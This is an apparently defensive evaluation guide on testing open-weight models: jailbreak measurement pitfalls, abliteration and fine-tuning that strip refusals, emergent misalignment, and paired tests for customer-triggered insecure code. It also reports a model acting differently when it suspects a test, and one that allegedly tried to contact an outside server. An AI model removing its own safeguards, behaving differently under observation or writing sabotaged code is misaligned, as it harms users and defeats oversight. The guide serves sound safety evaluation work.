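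The number of attempts strongly affects an attack's measured success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which one attack method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With 50 tries per request and a high randomness setting, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another large study had scored 88% on the same model.

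A red-team test may count an attack as successful if *any* try in a series produces a harmful answer, or only if *all* of them do, as in *The Great Pretender* (2026). With ten independent tries that each work half the time, the "any" rate is 99.9% and the "all" rate is 0.1%. For a leak of customer data, a buyer should care about the "any" rate, since the attacker needs only one success.

The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small, older models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of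 the "successes" were harmless. In 31 of 50 cases examined, the model had only translated the request back into English.

They also changed the number and arrangement of tries for two other attacks on one model. The first attack's score fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Suppose half the attacks on each model succeed. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but its measured attack success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

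Automated judges do particularly badly on the strange text that attacks often produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. These were hard cases, since they excluded answers that the first judge had passed, and judges do better on obvious refusals. But red-team reports consist mostly of flagged answers, so the result is relevant to them. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

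Some judges make the opposite mistake and miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that three general-purpose models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed their verdicts at least 57% of the time.

Finally, some prompts labeled harmful are benign. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers it, the attack success rate rises even though the model did nothing wrong.

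A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running its own comparison. The invoicing company could attack its candidate, the base model and one alternative with the same prompts, number of tries and judge, and have a person read every apparent success. Sending the same requests equally often without any attack would show how much the attacks raise the success rate. Published rates are still useful for deciding which models and kinds of attack to test.

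### What a pass finds and what it misses

Red-teaming is most reliable for showing that a weakness exists, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". If an attack makes the assistant reveal another firm's invoice, and works again when repeated, the weakness is real, whatever the overall success rate. A pass of a few days will also usually reveal missing safeguards and weaknesses that many attacks can exploit. It can show large differences between models too, provided testers attack them in the same way.

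Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, because they show only that the model resisted those particular attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks, but its developer could have seen many of them before release, and attackers will keep inventing others. A fixed set of attacks therefore becomes less useful with every new model, so the company should add new attacks each time it tests.

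Some models show signs of recognizing tests. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Test recognition is less likely to distort the result if the attacks look like the product's normal traffic, with realistic names, amounts and file formats.

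## Checking community fine-tunes and merges for lost safeguards

A community fine-tune or merge may have so few safeguards left that an attacker can get harmful output by asking directly, without the workarounds that a red-team pass looks for. Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose. Others weaken them by accident while training the model for harmless work, or by merging it with a model that refuses less. An uploader who weakens refusals by accident may not know it has happened.

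### Refusals removed on purpose

An "abliterated" model is one whose weights someone has edited to remove its refusals, usually without further training. The technique grew out of work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one direction in their internal activations, roughly a pattern that is strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones. If the weights can no longer produce that pattern, the model mostly stops refusing and otherwise behaves much as before. In September 2026, Guézennec counted 8,159 models on Hugging Face that carried the word "abliterated" (*IA sans censure (abliterated)*, 2026).

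*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared edited copies of models with their originals on 972 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, using the WildGuard classifier to label refusals. The original Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the harmful prompts, and a public abliterated copy refused 1.4%. The copy's average score on five capability tests was within a point of the original's. Ten varied harmful requests would usually be enough to detect a refusal gap this large, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests would refuse five or fewer out of ten only about 0.2% of the time.

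The label is unreliable. One of Young's own edits left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of harmful prompts, up from 89.3%. When Young repeated ten edits of two smaller models with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. Two uploads made with the same recipe can therefore have quite different safeguards.

### Refusals lost through ordinary training

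Qi and colleagues (2023) and He and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on harmless data could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes this work and reports the same result for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, trained on mathematics, sentiment labelling or code. Adding some harmful examples to the training data weakened the safeguards further.

Newer models have the same problem. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained four models for a single pass through harmless data from up to five fields. They measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests before and after, and it fell in 15 of 16 cases. The changes are in percentage points:

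| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code removed most of one Llama model's refusals but hardly affected Qwen, so a buyer can't predict the loss from the subject of the training data. The training recipe matters too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama 3.1 8B from training on the same kind of school mathematics problems, which caused a drop of under 3 points here. Each figure in the table comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

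Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safeguards. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some studies find that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, which later training can easily overwrite. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would also explain why refusals are often recoverable. In either case, the training examples that cause the damage look harmless and pass toxicity filters, so the invoicing company could read every support conversation the volunteers used and still not know whether the model had kept its safeguards.

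Seth and colleagues made their own fine-tunes, while Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used 15 benchmarks to compare public ones from Hugging Face with the original instruction-tuned models. For Llama 3.2 1B, they report average losses of 4.9 points on general safety and 4.8 on resisting requests for help with hacking. But these averages include Meta's pretrained version, which predates instruction training and so isn't a derivative. Without it, the seven derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points on general safety and 0.6 on resisting hacking requests. Individual results on hacking requests ranged from a 30-point loss to a 16-point gain.

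The four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B were about as safe as the original on average, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20 points. One gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 on accepting harmless requests, so it probably became more likely to refuse requests of any kind. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

Results can also vary by language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training in several languages changed compliance unevenly, and that a gentler training setup still produced significant changes in Gemma 3 1B. A company that sells in French and Polish should test refusals in both languages.

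### What merging does to safeguards

Merging can dilute safeguards because it averages weights. Suppose someone blends an instruction-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from, giving the instruction-tuned one a share λ:

merge = pretrained + λ × (instruction-tuned − pretrained)

The difference in brackets includes all the weight changes from safety training. With λ at 0.5, the merge keeps half of each change, but it may keep more or less than half of the refusals, because behavior doesn't change in proportion to weights.

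*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the pretrained share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to roughly the pretrained models' level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk for the public because the pretrained model is already available. The invoicing company would still lose some safeguards by using the merge instead of the instruction-tuned model.

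A merge may keep safeguards if all its parent models have them. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs, and the merges answered almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench. But those requests didn't include a jailbreak, and the merges inherited their shared ancestor's weaknesses to attack. Testers should therefore try any attack known to work on an ancestor.

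The same arithmetic can restore refusals. Seth and colleagues took the difference between a safety-trained model and its starting point and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained on mathematics. The refusal rate rose from 77.5% to 96.7%, above the original model's 80.3%. That average covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model also refused more harmless ones. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merge's safety may vary with the ability a task requires, and recommends looking beyond total scores.

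### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

A fine-tune can also misbehave on requests that nobody would expect a model to refuse. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

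Later experiments produced the same effect with other data and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a bad "persona" that the model had already learned to imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment. A narrowly trained model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The rate was 0% when the researchers blocked a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout training, but 27.5% when they blocked the same number of random directions.

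A single misalignment rate can hide which kinds of harm a model does. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They compared each trained model with the original on eight behaviors, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy, and excluded questions from the field it was trained in. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles across these behaviors. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also varied from question to question, so a test with only a few questions may miss it.

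Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning on sound data therefore probably carries little risk of causing it. The risk is greater when volunteers collect advice or code that nobody has checked, although Domingues and colleagues also cite cases of misalignment in which the individual training examples looked harmless.

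### Comparing a derivative with its base

Testers run the base model and the derivative on the same prompts and compare their responses item by item. The base must be the instruction-tuned release, because a pretrained model may have no refusals to lose. Testers also have to measure the base's safety rather than assume it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral's official 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests.

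The company would need four groups of prompts:

- Harmful requests of several kinds, in the product's languages.
- Harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a frozen program. They show whether a model that refuses more is really safer.
- Requests that break the product's own rules, such as asking for a backdated invoice.
- Ordinary open questions, to look for emergent misalignment.

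Testers run the base model and its derivative on the same harmful prompts, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and quantization, and with the correct chat template. They then count the prompts that only the base refuses (lost refusals) and those that only the derivative refuses (gained refusals), and compare the two counts with McNemar's test. They also run the base twice to estimate how many refusals change by chance.

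A refusal count doesn't show whether the remaining answers were harmful. In Young's main experiments, a second classifier judged 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals harmful, so about a quarter were apparently harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuned models often gave safe answers without refusing. Counting phrases such as "I can't help" can also overstate refusals. On eight public abliterated models, Young got a refusal rate of 22.9% by searching whole answers for such phrases and 6.4% with WildGuard, mainly because models often complied and added a disclaimer. People should read every lost refusal and a sample of the other answers, including apparent refusals.

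Reading the model's answers matters even more when checking product rules. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell from 91.5% to 87.5% on general harmful requests and from 8.3% to zero on prompts that invited unfair lending. The model had rarely refused the lending prompts even before this training, though Seth and colleagues call the second change a collapse. The fair-lending percentages all fit a set of 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none. The answers are better evidence of damage, because the share that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, which would be from 16 answers to 23.

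### An invented example

Suppose the invoicing company gives its candidate and the base 500 harmful requests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Category | Prompts | Base refuses | Candidate refuses | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 150 | 141 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Hacking | 150 | 132 | 135 | 5 | 8 |
| Harassment | 150 | 126 | 132 | 4 | 10 |
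| Invoice fraud | 50 | 44 | 29 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 500 | 443 | 440 | 27 | 24 |

The overall refusal rate falls only from 88.6% to 88.0%. The models disagree on 51 prompts, and on 27 of these the candidate is the one that doesn't refuse. If both models were equally likely to refuse, a result at least this unfavorable to the candidate would occur 39% of the time, so the candidate passes if judged on the overall rate alone.

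On invoice fraud, though, its refusal rate has dropped from 88% to 58%. The two models disagree on 17 prompts, and on 16 of them the original refused and the fine-tune complied. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 7,300 tries. This is strong evidence of a loss even after a Bonferroni correction for four categories, and invoice fraud is the most likely kind of misuse in an invoicing product.

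The testers then read the 16 answers. Nine would help a forger, four are safe advice on recognizing fake invoices, and three are too muddled to use. This gives the company nine specific failures to fix or block, which is more useful than knowing that refusals fell by 30 points.

The test can detect only large losses in small categories. With 50 prompts and a threshold of 1.25% (5% divided by four), the candidate would have to lose at least seven refusals, a fall of 14 percentage points, even if it gained none. The company should therefore write the most prompts for the harms it cares about most, even if that means fewer about weapons.

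### Why leaderboards, model cards and tested parents are not enough

Capability leaderboards consist of questions that a model should answer, so losing refusals doesn't lower a model's score and may even raise it. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, while its refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points from 87%. The credit-risk assistant's decisions scored better after training, but more of its answers used protected attributes.

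Safety leaderboards can also mislead. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% in AdvBench. A model card could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers opposite impressions of the model's safety.

Most uploaders of community models don't have a safety team, and many never run a refusal test. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, but their results still ranged from little change to large swings, whether or not the model card had safety notes. One copy of Llama 3.2 1B labelled "abliterated" scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety.

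Test results for the parent models help a buyer choose attacks and estimate what the derivative might do, but they apply to different weights. Further training may have changed the behavior on which the parent passed its tests. Tests of the parents also don't cover the merged model, and some backdoors appear only after merging. If the volunteers upload a new version, the buyer should repeat the comparison, even if they describe the change as minor.

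### Adopters who want fewer refusals

Some buyers regard lost refusals as an improvement. A security team may need a model to write attack code for its own systems, and a model that refuses harmless requests makes an ordinary product worse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that the cautious ones, such as Llama, tended to produce less unsafe output but refused more harmless prompts. In Young's experiments, 41 of 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals.

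These buyers can put the safeguards outside the model. Abliteration.ai advertises a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for red teams and similar users, along with a gateway that enforces the customer's own rules and keeps an audit log (*Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, company website). Such models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse, according to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026).

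Relying on a filter instead of the model's own refusals is reasonable for a company that controls every route to the model. A filter can apply rules that no laboratory would train into a general model, such as which customer may see which invoice, and engineers can change it without retraining the model. But a model that has lost its refusals provides no backup if the filter fails.

Testers should then judge the complete system by how much harmful output reaches users and how many harmful actions its tools carry out. They still run the paired comparison, because the buyer agreed only to fewer refusals, not to dishonesty or bad advice. They send the same prompts through the product with the filter on, including harmless ones that the filter should let through. They also check whether requests can bypass the filter, for example through tool calls, uploaded files or a second API address.

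The buyer should also check that removing refusals made the model more useful. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Testers should also switch the filter off in a test system and send a request. If the product still answers, a filter outage would leave customers talking to a model with no safeguards.

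## Testing code-generating models for insecure or planted vulnerabilities

A model that refuses every request to forge an invoice can still write a script that lets one customer read another's records. The invoicing company's assistant will write scripts that move customers' data, so the company also has to test whether the assistant's code is secure.

Suppose the candidate model writes a script for a bank, and the script has an SQL injection flaw. The script inserts user input directly into a database command, so an attacker can enter their own command. The model may write flawed code at the same rate for everyone. Its rate may vary unintentionally with details irrelevant to the task, such as the customer's country. Or someone may have trained it to write vulnerable code for that bank.

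One flawed script can't show which explanation is right, because flawed code is common. Veracode (2026), a software security company, found a security flaw in 38% of the tasks it gave to current models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that makes every script for this bank vulnerable, and the others write flawed scripts 38% of the time. One flawed script raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to only about 0.26%. Ten flawed scripts out of ten would be much stronger evidence that something is wrong, but the tasks might just be hard. To find out, the company has to give the model the same tasks for a different customer.

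### Ways to find flaws in generated code

Static analysis tools scan source code, without running it, for dangerous patterns such as a database command built from user input. Most of the earlier studies listed by Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues in *WildCode Revisited* relied mainly on these tools. They are cheap and fast, but each supports only certain programming languages, and they are poor at detecting omissions, such as a missing permission check.

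Exploit tests run the generated program and attack it. BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, does this to web applications with a set of ready-made attacks. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but the test finds only flaws for which somebody has written an attack. The test also needs to check that the program works, because broken code, or code that denies every request, can look secure (*A.S.E 2.0*, 2026).

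A language model can also read the code and score its security. It can detect a missing login page in any programming language, but it makes the errors described earlier for automated judges.

Any of these methods can measure how often a model writes flawed code. To find out whether that rate depends on the customer, testers use a paired-context test, in which they keep the task the same and change only the description of who the code is for. The benchmark in *A.S.E 2.0* applies the same idea to the surrounding code, keeping the task and prompt fixed and changing one element, such as a safeguard or an insecure example.

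A paired test needs harmless control phrases, because almost any change of wording may affect the security of the code. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase or clause at a time from 150 programming requests, which gave 4,320 variants for each of three programming languages. The three open-weight models they tested wrote insecure code more often when certain parts, particularly conditions and qualifiers, were missing. Adding "for a bank" could likewise change the code for reasons unrelated to banks.

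### How often current models write insecure code

In October 2026, Veracode asked 18 models for code in four programming languages without mentioning security. On average, their code had a security flaw in 38% of tasks, down from 44% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, with flaws in 27% of tasks.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection 84% of the time, both about the same as in July. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a website runs code that an attacker has slipped into a page, only 18% of the time, up from 15%. Most of the overall gain must therefore have come from the fourth kind, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Veracode did not publish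 the number of tasks in each category, so it is hard to judge how much a change of a few points matters.

Other tests give very different rates. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July study in which Ilya Kabanov gave four leading models 200 tasks, each designed to invite a particular flaw. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Checkmarx, which sells application security, funded the study but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. By contrast, in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), ten open-weight models wrote code with a weakness of at least medium severity only 2% to 5% of the time under ordinary conditions.

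These figures, like attack success rates, depend on the tasks and on what counts as a failure, so a buyer should compare models only on the same test.

Surrounding code can matter more than the choice of model. In *Hidden in the Comments*, the rate of vulnerable code rose to between 77% and 92% when the code the models were working on contained insecure instructions. Screening the output missed a substantial share of the vulnerable code. An attacker who can edit the company's code files may therefore get vulnerable scripts from a model that nobody has tampered with.

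### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known paired-context study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories. They put a short description of the customer in the system prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and tried 121 variants, including one with no description. They ran each combination of task and variant five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

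DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished and had an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Applications for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

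DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused. This gap is too large to plausibly be noise, so the model treats at least one of these groups differently, but the evidence about code security is weaker.

### How certain is the Tibet result?

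The Tibet variant had 250 answers (50 × 5), of which 68 (27.2%) were vulnerable. If the baseline also had 250 answers, 47 or 48 of those were vulnerable, a difference of about 20.

If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.272 × 0.728/250 + 0.19 × 0.81/250) ≈ 3.8 points

If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 15.6 points. But five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between them, 250 answers give about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −4.5 and 20.9 points.

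That calculation ignores the pairing, which helps because both conditions used the same 50 tasks. The better method is to subtract the two rates for each task and average the 50 differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the task differences / √50

CrowdStrike's article doesn't give the differences for individual tasks. In a favorable case, mentioning Tibet has the same effect on every task, and the differences vary only because of randomness between runs. With the same correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 19 points and the standard error is 2.7 points. The interval runs from 3.0 to 13.4 points, with a p-value of about 0.2%. If the effect varies between tasks, the interval is wider.

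There were also 120 variants to compare with the baseline, so at the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant even if none had any effect. Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold to 0.04%, and the p-value of 0.2% doesn't meet it. If CrowdStrike chose the Tibet example because it was the most extreme, that example alone is not convincing.

The other variants could provide better evidence. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organizations, 12 general settings and nine geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as one of the settings and one of the phrases. Since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121, the researchers probably tried every setting with every phrase. Tibet would then appear in 12 variants with 3,000 answers in total, and a similar rise in most of those variants would be hard to dismiss as chance. CrowdStrike reports significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't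 name the statistical test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The judge adds uncertainty. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy (77 correct, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 95%). If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. But the judge might grade code more harshly when a page title contains the word "Uyghur", which could create a gap where none exists. Testers should remove such clues before grading.

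CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. The researchers suggest that the result may be a form of the emergent misalignment described in the previous section, but they did not test this explanation.

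### A failed replication and a second study

One attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each. It found no noticeable difference using either a judge that scored from 1 to 5 or one that answered a yes-or-no question specific to each task. Static analysis of 282 samples from another benchmark also showed no noticeable difference.

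This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. Even under the favorable assumptions above, a test with 20 tasks would miss a rise from 19% to 27.2% about half the time. The scoring judge also rated 85% of the ordinary answers vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike's rate for the same model was 19%, so the tasks and grading can evidently change the baseline more than fourfold. The post acknowledges that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people who wrote the post had no security background.

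The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US defense contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the vulnerability of code written for a US government agency with that of code for an unnamed user:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
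| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The rise for Qwen3-Coder is very large, but the sample behind it may be small. The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is an average of about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and customer descriptions. If a model refuses more often for some customers than for others, the remaining answers may come from different tasks for different customers, which would make the comparison less fair.

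Booz Allen reports that Claude, the American model, did not show the behavior. But Claude's score fell by almost as much as MiniMax's rose, so mentioning the government may have led Claude to write safer code. Sensitivity to the customer's identity is therefore not necessarily a sign of hostile training.

Outside experts who spoke to Fox News disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the prompts unnatural and the evidence too weak to support claims about Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the practical difference was probably small. Booz Allen itself recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure.

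Fox News got no reply from the four Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* that DeepSeek had not officially responded to CrowdStrike's earlier findings on the same subject.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behavior, followed up on the Qwen result with exploit tests. It repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B for a web service where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret, changing only the customer named in the system prompt (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*).

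Hirundo built 190 applications each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers, then ran BaxBench's attacks against them. In a smaller experiment with a security instruction in the prompt, it built 70 applications for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports the underlying rates. At least one attack worked on 70% of the applications for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. Nearly half of the Hong Kong group's applications let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of the neutral ones. With the security instruction, 74% of the US contractor's applications and 59% of the neutral ones were exploitable.

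If the percentages refer to all 190 applications in each group, the gap between the two contractors is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 20.6 and a p-value of about 0.02. This is moderate evidence of a difference on this task. Hirundo chose the task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, so the average gap on other work is probably smaller. Building the same application 190 times makes the estimate for that application more precise but gives no information about payment scripts.

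BaxBench's leaderboard counts only applications that pass a full functional test. Hirundo also included applications that could sign users up and log them in but failed other parts of the test, because a model this small rarely passes everything. A careful customer would therefore have rejected many of the applications in the comparison anyway.

Hirundo, which sells the remedy it tested, changed the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. None of the three gaps was significant in the modified copy, and Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. The original gaps already suggest this, since Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer. The loss of significance is weaker evidence, because a real gap can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of this size. In another comparison, the modified model still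 wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, so the type of organization may matter as well as the country.

As of November 1, 2026, no third party had published a replication, and the Qwen team had not responded. Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose, although Luria's article repeatedly uses the word "backdoors".

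### Has anyone found a planted vulnerability?

No public evidence shows that anyone has planted a vulnerability in a widely used released coding model. CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. Booz Allen saw no models inserting backdoors into code and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. Heim called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately installed these particular triggers. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere alleged that a model from its rival Alibaba had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a test (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). That allegation concerns an attempted upload rather than vulnerable code.

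The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a model can be trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gives a certain year.

A crude planted vulnerability would probably look different from the shifts in these studies. Flaws might appear in nearly every answer for one customer and at the usual rate for everyone else. The same unusual flaw might recur, or the model might produce a flaw that its base model did not. A more careful attacker could raise the rate by only ten points, which would look just like an accident of training. Only evidence about the model's training, such as the training data or internal records, could then establish intent.

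The company doesn't need to know the intent to reject a model that writes weaker code for its customers.

### A paired test with the company's own customers

The invoicing company can run a paired test on its candidate as follows:

1. Collect about 75 programming tasks that customers really request, and write a functional test and at least one attack for each. Leave out any security instructions that the product won't add itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found, in real conversations with ChatGPT, that users seldom ask about the security of the code.
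2. Write eight versions of the system prompt. One names no customer, and two name harmless ones, such as a football club and a hobby photographer. The other five name the company itself, a bank, a hospital, a public agency and a customer in its main foreign market.
3. Run each task five times with each version, in random order and with the product's normal settings. This produces 3,000 programs.
4. Run the programs in a sandbox, attack them and scan them with a static analyzer. Remove customers' names before a person or a judge model reads the code.
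5. For each of the five business versions, subtract the neutral flaw rate from the flaw rate task by task, and average the differences. Count refusals and broken programs separately.

The figure of 75 tasks comes from the same kind of formula as the earlier sample sizes:

tasks = (2.58 + 0.84)² × variance of the task differences / δ²

Here 2.58 corresponds to a 1% threshold (5% divided among five comparisons), and δ is a rise of 10 percentage points. The variance is about 0.065 if 30% of programs normally have a flaw, runs of the same task correlate at 0.5, and the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A pilot with ten or twenty tasks would give the company a better estimate of the variance.

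The prompts naming the two harmless customers show how much the wording alone changes the rate. If naming the football club changes the rate by six points compared with naming no customer, a six-point rise for the bank could also be due to wording.

A prompt that mentions "a bank" may not trigger a backdoor tied to one customer's name, so the company also needs to test specific names. It can try the names of its 200 largest customers on ten tasks each, which takes only 2,000 programs. If 30% of programs normally contain flaws, nine or more flawed programs out of ten would occur by chance for only about one name in 7,000. This search would miss a small increase in the flaw rate, but it would find a trigger that nearly always works, provided the trigger is one of the names tried and the tests can detect the payload.

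Standard attacks may not reveal a planted vulnerability. For example, a script that sends a copy of each payment's details elsewhere can work perfectly and resist every attack in the test. The sandbox should therefore record every network connection, file and software library that the generated programs use, so that testers can look for any that appear only in programs generated for one customer.

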